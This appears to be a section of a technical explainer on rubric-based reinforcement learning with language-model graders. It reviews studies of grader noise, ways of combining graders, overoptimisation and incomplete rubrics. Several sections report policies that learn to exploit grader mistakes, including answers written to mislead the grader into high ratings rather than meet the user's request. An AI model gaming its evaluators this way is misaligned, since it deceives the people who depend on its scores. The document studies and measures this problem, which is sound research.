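$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta_j|}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

If the error in the ibuprofen group has a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.73. Answers 1 and 3, which are four and five points from the average, get the right sign at least 99% of the time. Answer 4 gets it 88% of the time, and answer 2, which is only one point below average, gets it 72% of the time.

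For an answer exactly one standard deviation from the group's average, the probability depends only on the group's size and the ratio of the true variance to the error variance. For groups of eight, Zheng and colleagues calculate a probability of 78% when the ratio is 0.5, 86% when it is 1, 93% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4.

The essay study gives an idea of realistic values. Dividing the variance between essays by the two sources of error that remain in a group gives a ratio of about 2.6, which means the sign would be right 96% of the time. This is probably too high for a GRPO group, because all its answers come from one policy, while the essays came from many students and Sunkavalli chose them to cover a wide range of scores. If the answers had half the standard deviation of the essays, the sign would be right 80% of the time. The "right" sign here is the one the twelve models would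 give on average, and an expert might disagree with it.

Zheng and colleagues consider their formula optimistic because most answers lie within one standard deviation of the average and real graders have systematic preferences, such as for longer answers. They also cite correlated errors within a group, but these do harm when they are tied to a feature that only some of the answers have. An error that raises every answer's score equally cancels out, just as a grader's severity does.

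Whether a grader's errors are independent or systematic matters more for training than how large they are. Independent errors raise the scores of a given kind of answer in one group and lower them in another, so over thousands of groups their main effect is to waste computation. A grader that prefers long answers scores them too high in every group, so those errors don't cancel out.

### Five graders with the same rubrics

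Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested how much the choice of grader changes the trained model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics with each of five graders, keeping everything else the same. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating. They also tried pairs of graders. The table shows scores on the English part of HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini and, for some runs, also by a model from an unrelated family.

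| Grader used in training | Tested with GPT-4o-mini | Tested with GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with removal | 0.347 | 0.322 |
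| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting and removal | 0.364 | 0.355 |

With identical rubrics, the model trained with the best single grader gained 0.082 over the untrained model, and the one trained with the worst gained 0.039. The difference of 0.043 is about as large as the entire gain from training with the worst grader.

It is less clear which grader is best. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini leads narrowly when GPT-4o-mini also grades the test, but its score drops by 0.031 under the independent grader, while the score of the model trained with DeepSeek drops by less than 0.01. In another run, with the larger GPT-4o as the training grader, the score fell from 0.335 to 0.285. The models trained with OpenAI's graders apparently learned something that GPT-4o-mini rewards and GLM does not. This might also explain why GPT-4o-mini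 beat GPT-OSS-120B in the first column despite agreeing much less often with Mahmoud and colleagues' reference models.

Answer length also affects the comparison. On a test of 1,000 prompts that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, the untrained model averaged 1,610 characters and scored 0.266. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B averaged 4,742 characters and scored 0.208, with nearly all of its answers hitting the limit. It had scored 0.322 when the limit was eight times as high. When length was penalised during training with GPT-4o-mini, the average fell from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Much of the extra text evidently did not improve the answers. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, shortened the answers about as much and left the score unchanged.

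#### Combining two graders

Training on a plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings produced a model that scored 0.307, between the results of using either grader alone. Liu and colleagues argue that when two graders strongly disagree, the average is a rating that neither would have given. Averaging also gives the worse grader as much weight as the better one. The researchers therefore tried two other ways of combining the ratings.

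The first is confidence weighting. A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating before it produces one. From these probabilities, Liu and colleagues calculate the grader's expected rating on a scale from 1 to 5 and the variance around it, and give the grader the weight

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\text{variance}}$$

Suppose one grader puts all its probability on 4, while another puts half on 2 and half on 4. The first has an expected rating of 4, a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

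The second way is to remove answers on which the graders disagree. If the gap between the two ratings exceeds 30% of the scale's range (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the answer's reward becomes the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so it has no effect on the update.

Confidence weighting alone scored 0.330, slightly below either of its two graders. Adding removal raised this to 0.364, the best result in the study.

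In further runs, Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, and two answers that the models rated differently show what confidence weighting and removal can and can't correct. In the first case, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini's expected rating was 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek's was 1.96. GPT-4o-mini had put nearly all the probability on 5, so confidence weighting would have given its plainly mistaken rating almost full weight. Removal does better, but it only sets the advantage to zero, and an answer that contradicts the rubric probably deserved a negative one. In the second case, the answer chose the right hormone but left out a mechanism that the rubric required, and the expected ratings were 4.00 and 2.63.

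The two graders disagreed enough on a quarter of 25,600 answers for those answers to be removed, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of them. This disagreement is mostly a difference in severity. Correcting for each grader's usual severity before comparing ratings might save many of these answers. Only those on which the graders disagree about more than severity would then be removed.

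#### How large is the gain?

The best combination scores 0.025 higher than the best single grader, and 0.023 higher when the independent grader does the scoring. The 95% confidence intervals for the first comparison, 0.353 to 0.374 and 0.329 to 0.349, don't overlap. But they account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs.

Other results in the paper suggest that this variation could be large. With Gemini and DeepSeek on the smaller test, the score was 0.314 with no answers removed, 0.273 with about 2% removed, and 0.330 with about 5% removed. Chance differences between training runs would explain this more simply than a real effect that hurts at 2% and helps at 5%. If so, those differences are larger than the headline gain. For the winning pair, on half of the test set, lowering the removal threshold from 30% to 25% cut the score from 0.365 to 0.235,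 below the untrained model's score on the full set.

Liu and colleagues consider removal the more important of the two methods, which fits the Gemini and DeepSeek results. The evidence from the other pair, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, is weaker. The score rose only from 0.339 to 0.342 when GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek just helped decide which answers to remove. It was 0.295 when removal was combined with equally weighted whole-number ratings from both models.

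On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method. The best combination of graders averaged 0.412 and the best single grader 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant. So there is good evidence that the choice of grader matters, but only a promising first result for this way of combining them. The two graders together do cost less, at $4.46 per run compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone.

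### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging works well on random noise. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, train a grader to score the better of two answers higher, and compare one grading of an answer with the average of $n$ gradings of the other. If the noise is independent and normal, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for both answers, and the true difference in score is $\Delta$, the comparison comes out right with probability

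$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

When the true scores of two responses differ by one standard deviation of the grading noise, the chance of ranking them correctly is 76% if each is graded once. Averaging four gradings of one response raises this to 81%, and averaging more can raise it to at most 84%, because the other response is still graded only once. Averaging gradings of both would remove that limit.

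But the average of repeated gradings by one model converges on that model's own average score, including any bias in it. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a grader weighs one person's needs too heavily, averaging many calls doesn't correct the weights. In the essay study, averaging three gradings would cut the variance from repetition from 1,877 squared points to 626, but it wouldn't reduce the 3,471 that comes from a grader's tendency to score particular essays higher or lower.

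Using different models can reduce this second kind of error, to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If $K$ graders have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of two graders removes a quarter of the error variance, and averaging more graders can remove at most half. Removing answers that graders disagree on also leaves their shared errors in place, because graders that make the same mistake don't disagree.

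Correcting against human scores can remove some of the error that graders share. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each model's average error, then subtracted it from the model's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error is noise in the human scores. However, the correction removed only each model's average error, which GRPO cancels anyway.

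Liu and colleagues found that, on the 132 HealthBench conversations labelled as emergencies, the models trained with each of the five single graders scored below the untrained model, as did those trained with each of the two pairs of graders tested there. The graders may share a fault, but all seven runs also used the same rubrics, so the rubrics may be the cause instead.

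## What happens when the model learns the grader's mistakes?

In a one-off evaluation, a grader that mistakes a vague remark for a proper warning gives one answer a few points too many. If it makes the same mistake with every model tested, their ranking hardly changes. In training, the score also affects what the policy writes next, so the policy can learn to write more of the vague remarks that the grader wrongly rewards.

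### How a small error grows

In the ibuprofen example, the grader wrongly credited answer 2's vague remark about blood pressure, which made the answer's advantage positive. The update then makes the remark a little more likely, so more answers in later groups contain it. The grader credits it again, and further updates make it more likely still.

The remark earns four points, the same as the real warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so training does not favor the warning. Once every answer in a group contains one or the other, criterion B adds four points to all of them and cancels out, as F did. The policy then learns nothing more about blood pressure from this rubric, even if many of its answers never state the risk.

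As training proceeds, the grader tends to wrongly withhold credit less often and wrongly give it more often. If the grader misses a correct warning because of its wording, for example, that wording loses points, and the policy drifts towards wording that the grader recognises.

A policy learns to exploit a grader's mistake sooner if it already often writes the kind of answer that triggers the mistake and the grader often accepts such answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply these two rates to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. Suppose a training step samples 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the grader wrongly accepts 60% of the time receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and that the grader wrongly accepts 90% of the time receives about 2.3, so the first should spread sooner.

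The experiments testing this used a small maths policy and model graders that compared its answers with known solutions. In all 12 main runs where a pattern took hold, the first pattern to take hold had the highest product. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related graders in all three runs, and the less accurate one in only one of three.

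The model exploited the grader's mistakes only on hard problems. When most answers in a group fail, one that wrongly passes scores well above the group average. The advantage of such an answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy these patterns first because it almost never produced them on its own, so their experiment doesn't show how often such exploitation arises naturally. A policy probably needs less help to exploit a grader's errors on rubric criteria, since language models already write vague remarks often.

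### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such errors grow during rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The four runs otherwise used the same settings. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training.

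The panel's majority agreed with GPT-OSS-120B more often than with GPT-4o-mini. The first two rows of the table break down each grader's errors on the untrained model's answers, as percentages of all verdicts. The other rows describe the training runs.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly credits | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
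| Wrongly refuses | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Exploitation rate | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

A false-positive rate of 10% matters because the untrained model met few criteria to begin with. The panel gave it a score of about 0.25 in medicine. If the model met 25 of every 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would correctly credit about 18 of those and wrongly credit 10 others. More than a third of the credits would then be wrong before any training.

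The exploitation rate measures what happens next. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts and looked at the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

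Here $N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over the criteria of all the test prompts.

Suppose the policy's latest answer to the ibuprofen question newly earns criteria A, B and E, worth 5, 4 and 2 points. All three panel models accept E, all three reject B, and two of the three reject A. Only B counts as wrong, because the panel must be unanimous, so the rate is 4/11, or 36%. If a majority were enough, A would count too and the rate would be 9/11, or 82%. The unanimity rule therefore makes the published rates cautious estimates of how often the panel would object.

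With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose in both fields, reaching nearly two-thirds by the end of the medical run. With GPT-OSS-120B, this share stayed within a few points of where it started. Its level is hard to interpret, because a borderline criterion can gain and lose credit by chance between checkpoints and count as new each time. But this would happen with either grader, so it doesn't easily explain why the share rose only with GPT-4o-mini.

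Using a larger policy did not prevent the increase. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies did earn higher scores from the panel.

#### How much harm did the weak grader do?

The policy still improved when trained with the weak grader. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. Most of the gain in the panel's scores came early and lasted, but the second half of training increased the reward without improving those scores further.

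HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as its grader, gives a similar picture for the medical runs. The untrained model scored 0.214. Under GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. (The paper says that the weak-grader run lost 25% of its gain, but its own table implies 19%.)

The remaining 15–28% under GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues treat these credits as grader errors that a better grader would reduce further. But when they compared graders with human experts, using other rubrics and answers from older models, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel models. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel is therefore a better judge than GPT-4o-mini but not clearly better than GPT-OSS-120B, and when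 the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree, an expert might side with either.

Mahmoud and colleagues also lacked the computing power for more than one training run in each of the four settings, so their confidence intervals don't cover variation between runs. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appears in two fields and at three policy sizes, but small differences between runs are less reliable.

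### Three kinds of wrong credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, about seven times as many under GPT-4o-mini as under GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each wrongly credited criterion with the training grader's explanation and the panel's objections, and asked for one sentence on why the grader had failed. They then grouped these sentences into three families.

A rubric printed in *Rubric Dropout* can illustrate all three. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The criteria below come from that rubric, but the answers are invented.

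**Partly met compound criteria** made up 36% of the cases. For example, one criterion requires the answer to say that an injury is much less common after age five and very rare after seven. The grader gives full credit to an answer that includes only the part about age five. Nearly all of these cases involved a missing part like this, and the rest were lists with too few items.

**Inferred content** accounted for 35%. For example, a grader may conclude that an answer giving the usual age as one to four implies that the injury is very rare after seven, although the answer does not state this. In about half of these cases, the main claim was present but a required reason or qualification was missing. For example, another criterion requires the answer to attribute the decline after age five to the development of ligaments and bones, and a grader might credit an answer that only reports the decline.

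**Loose matching** made up the remaining 29%. The rubric requires a peak between two and three years of age, but a grader that checks only the topic accepts "peaks in early childhood." Less often, the grader accepted a specific but different claim in place of the required one.

In all these errors, the grader credits an answer that mentions a subject without saying what the criterion requires. A policy can therefore earn credit by mentioning many things briefly, which is consistent with answer length growing faster under the weaker grader.

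The proportions of the three families hardly changed during training, or between fields and graders. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. Better instructions may not be enough to prevent them. The grading prompt already included an instruction to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing, yet giving credit despite a missing part was still the most common single error. However, language models both described and classified the failures, and GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose verdicts defined them. Some of the uniformity may come from how GPT-5.4 describes mistakes.

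### When two graders' scores move apart

The idea that optimising an imperfect score eventually harms the real goal is older than rubric rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for learned reward models. A large reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked the large one's score, which rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, they describe the large model's score with the formula

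$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The value of $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, but $\beta$ was lower for larger ones, so their peak came later and was higher.

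A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which GRPO also includes, made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve this trade-off. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later research found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

*Rubric Dropout* provides a clear example with rubrics. The paper tests a remedy that randomly leaves criteria out of the reward, and the example comes from its baseline runs, which train Qwen3-8B without the remedy and use GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations that weren't in the training data. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every training answer.

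Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. Sonnet's score fell more steeply after training on science rubrics, dropping from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

The errors were almost all wrong credits. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of HealthBench-Hard's positive criteria and Sonnet credited 48.7%. In 41.5% of cases GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that Sonnet refused, and in 2.5% it refused one that Sonnet credited. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rates for medicine on the untrained model's answers were 10.3% wrong credits and 6.8% wrong refusals. The two studies used different rubrics, policies and reference graders, so the comparison isn't clean, but the difference is what one would expect if training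 removes wrong refusals and multiplies wrong credits. It also suggests that a grader's error rate can be much higher on the answers that training produces than on answers from before training.

This study and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues are not fully independent. Both come from Scale AI, and they share an author, a collection of training rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as a grader. *Rubric Dropout* also uses only one training run for nearly every setting.

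#### Why a fixed bias can't explain it

Sonnet might simply be stricter than GPT-4o-mini. But if each grader's bias is fixed, that can't account for the diverging curves. Write $q$ for the average true quality of the policy's answers, and $b_T$ and $b_R$ for the biases of the training and reference graders. Their average scores are

$$T = q + b_T, \qquad R = q + b_R$$

If the biases stay constant, any change in $q$ moves both scores by the same amount in the same direction. The gap between them can be large, but it can't grow. In general,

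$$\Delta T - \Delta R = \Delta b_T - \Delta b_R$$

so when the gap on HealthBench-Hard grew by 15 points, at least one grader's bias must have changed as the answers changed.

A widening gap between the graders' scores would alone be weaker evidence of reward hacking than one score rising while the other falls. If one grader gave only half a point for every point of real improvement, the gap would grow even without reward hacking, but both scores would still rise.

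Independent noise in the training grader's scores can't make the reference score fall either. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, true quality should rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the noisy score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the quality, two-thirds of the measured gain is real. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative. Generally, the true score can fall while the measured score rises only if the grader rewards something the policy can produce more of at the expense of quality.

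This argument shows that a grader's bias changed, but not which grader's. Sonnet may have become harsher as the answers became longer and more repetitive, perhaps harsher than a doctor would be. Part of the decline in its scores would then be due to error in the reference grader. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges this possibility but notes that late in the baseline runs, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and that every late answer in the science run hit the length limit. A real loss of quality is therefore the more likely explanation, but no human graded the answers.

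#### Adding a known bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids some of this uncertainty by adding the bias deliberately. One grader scores each answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can track the score without the bonus.

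Qwen3-4B was trained in eight settings, with four kinds of grader bias on each of two tasks. In six settings, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus from the bias stalled or fell. This began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In health training, the bias towards self-praise did the most harm. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without the bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1.

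The other two settings showed no hacking. The researchers suggest that the rewarded feature was too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover it in time. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw spreads only if the policy already produces what triggers it. The bonus was very large, given that the researchers counted any answer scoring above 0.5 without it as a success. The experiment shows that grader bias can cause this pattern, but a subtler bias might take longer or do less damage.

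### When the reference grader makes the same mistake

Comparing two graders reveals an error only if they don't share it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when graders share an error. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference grader, trained smaller graders to reproduce its ratings, and then used the smaller graders to train policies.

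Every grader that gave a rating without first reasoning led to reward hacking. Larger graders delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak, much as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' work. Giving a 14-billion-parameter grader rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B slightly raised its agreement with the reference, but the policy still learned to exploit the grader.

With graders that had learned to imitate the reference's reasoning as well as its ratings, the policies earned high scores from both the training grader and GPT-OSS-120B. But when the team read 100 answers from one of these policies, it found the same trick throughout. The answers did not do what the user had asked, and contained text that misled the grader into rating them highly. The trick still worked after the team added warnings about it to the reference grader's instructions. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about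 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1.

Two scores that rise together are therefore weaker evidence of improvement than they look, especially when one grader has learned from the other. When the team trained reasoning graders without showing them the reference's reasoning, the policies fooled only the training grader. A panel of models from different companies, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, should share fewer weaknesses, but it requires three expensive gradings per answer. This is one reason they propose a cheaper warning sign based on the policy's own probabilities.

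The strong grader in the medical and science runs was also GPT-OSS-120B, and the exploitation rate under it might not have stayed flat in a longer run. Those runs lasted about 475 steps. In the experiments with reasoning graders, the reference score rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose sharply, apparently once the policies had found a trick that worked. However, the set-ups are too different for their step counts to be directly comparable.

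## What happens when the rubric leaves something out?

Even a grader that never makes a mistake will miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In the ibuprofen example, answer 1 earns 17 of 20 points. It would still earn 17 if it also falsely claimed that lisinopril stops working after two weeks, or if it added three paragraphs on the history of painkillers, because none of the six criteria covers either fault.

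The rubric also favors longer answers. Criteria A to E are presence-based, meaning an answer meets them by including something. Extra text can gain these points but can't lose them unless it contradicts what came before. Only F is absence-based, and it covers just one kind of bad advice. Suppose answer 1 had five more sentences, one suggesting paracetamol and four making false claims about lisinopril. Its score would rise from 17 points to the full 20 and its advantage from +1.18 to +1.43, so training would reinforce all five sentences more strongly than it had reinforced the shorter answer.

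### Optimising part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a shared limit stops them all from rising indefinitely. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine improves this objective as far as the limit allows.

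If the process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would improve the objective, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example has four attributes of a content feed, but two are enough to show the effect. Let an answer have completeness $x$ and accuracy $y$, both starting at 6. Its value is $x + y$, subject to the shared limit $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$ and to $x, y \ge 0$. The objective counts only completeness. Suppose the machine raises completeness and keeps accuracy at 6 until it reaches the limit.

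| Stage | Completeness (rewarded) | Accuracy (omitted) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Limit reached | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Past the limit | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective works well at first, because completeness can rise without any loss of accuracy. The total reaches 14, close to the best possible 14.1. After that, each gain in completeness reduces accuracy by more than the gain is worth. The final answer is worse than the first, even though the objective rises throughout.

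The floor at zero keeps the loss small here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the total value below any given level. They also show that revising the objective during optimisation can prevent this.

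### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists had already studied a similar problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to teach what was on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

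In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into tested skills and $t_2$ into untested ones, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. Pay depends only on the first. Teachers still do some untested work because they enjoy it, up to the point where a little more would start to feel like a burden. In symbols, $C_2 = 0$, where subscripts mark derivatives. If more test preparation makes other teaching more tiring, the teacher reaches that point sooner. Differentiating $C_2 = 0$ gives the rate at which untested work changes:

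$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what an extra unit of each kind of effort is worth to the school. Allowing for the work it displaces, an extra unit of test preparation is worth

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

The best rate of pay for test results has the same sign as this expression. If an extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, and that teaching is worth twice as much per hour, the two terms cancel and the school should pay nothing for test results. But if the two kinds of work support each other, $C_{12}$ is negative, and rewarding test results improves both.

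Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor who can shift attention freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for the measured task, even if that task is measured perfectly. For the same reason, a more accurate grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to language models. They assume that a model behaves as if it divided a fixed budget of effort among different qualities. Let $w_i$ be what quality $i$ is really worth and $r_i$ the reward for it. The model acts as if the quality had the weight

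$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reward drives behaviour. Suppose completeness and accuracy are both worth 1, only completeness earns a reward, also of 1, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Effort is then proportional to the square of the weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy gets 20% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%, and the total value is 5% below the best possible. With $\lambda = 0.9$, accuracy gets 1% of the effort and the loss is 23%.

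Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation. But in their proof they compare the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. A model trained on an incomplete rubric can fall short of the ideal and still be much better than it was.

### How well does the theory fit text?

Some of the assumptions fit well. Mahmoud and colleagues limited answers to 2,000 tokens during training, and readers have limited patience too. Every sentence written to meet a criterion uses some of that space, so completeness trades off against conciseness.

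Accuracy doesn't have to compete with the rewarded qualities for space or effort, since a true sentence needs no more room than a false one and checking facts doesn't tire a language model. Training also stops long before the end state in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model helps preserve habits that earn no reward. A quality the rubric omits should therefore suffer mainly when the behaviour that earns points also damages it.

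*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) supports this with an experiment that used learned reward models instead of rubrics. Wang, Du and colleagues trained two small policies, each with two reward models, and repeated every run three times. Neither reward model checked facts, and both scored an answer about the same whether or not it repeated a user's wrong suggestion. But the one built on Qwen scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty, while the one built on Llama favoured answers that explained how to look something up.

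The researchers then asked the policies about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns. Before training, the two policies invented details 83% and 95% of the time. Training with the Qwen reward model raised these rates to 97% and 100%. With the Llama reward model, they fell to 17% and 30%, but those policies left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The policies' tendency to accept a user's wrong suggestion, which neither reward model rewarded or penalised, barely changed.

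The policies changed most where the reward favoured a particular behaviour, and much less where it only left something out. Leaving out accuracy still did harm, though. With the Qwen reward model, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 41% to 35% for one policy and from 35% to 30% for the other. The two reward models differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a single preference.

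### The same graders with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in rubric training. For 500 prompts, they compared the untrained model's answers with the final answers of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training graders. Their panel of three strong models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. Without the rubric, the panel saw each pair in both orders and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

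The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The same three models made both sets of judgments, so a difference in the graders' capability doesn't explain the reversal.

The table gives the average rubric-free ratings. The last column comes from repeating the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

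| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the first set of prompts, only completeness improved, and the overall ratings from all three panel models fell by between 0.74 and 1.39 points. Training with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 under the stronger grader. A better grader therefore helps a good deal, but in all four runs the model that had never trained on a rubric still received higher rubric-free ratings.

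The result on HealthBench is much weaker. The rubric-free panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts without ties, which is not far from an even split. But the official HealthBench score, which also comes from rubrics, rose by nearly half over the same training, so someone who saw only that score would conclude that the answers had improved greatly.

### What the criteria asked for

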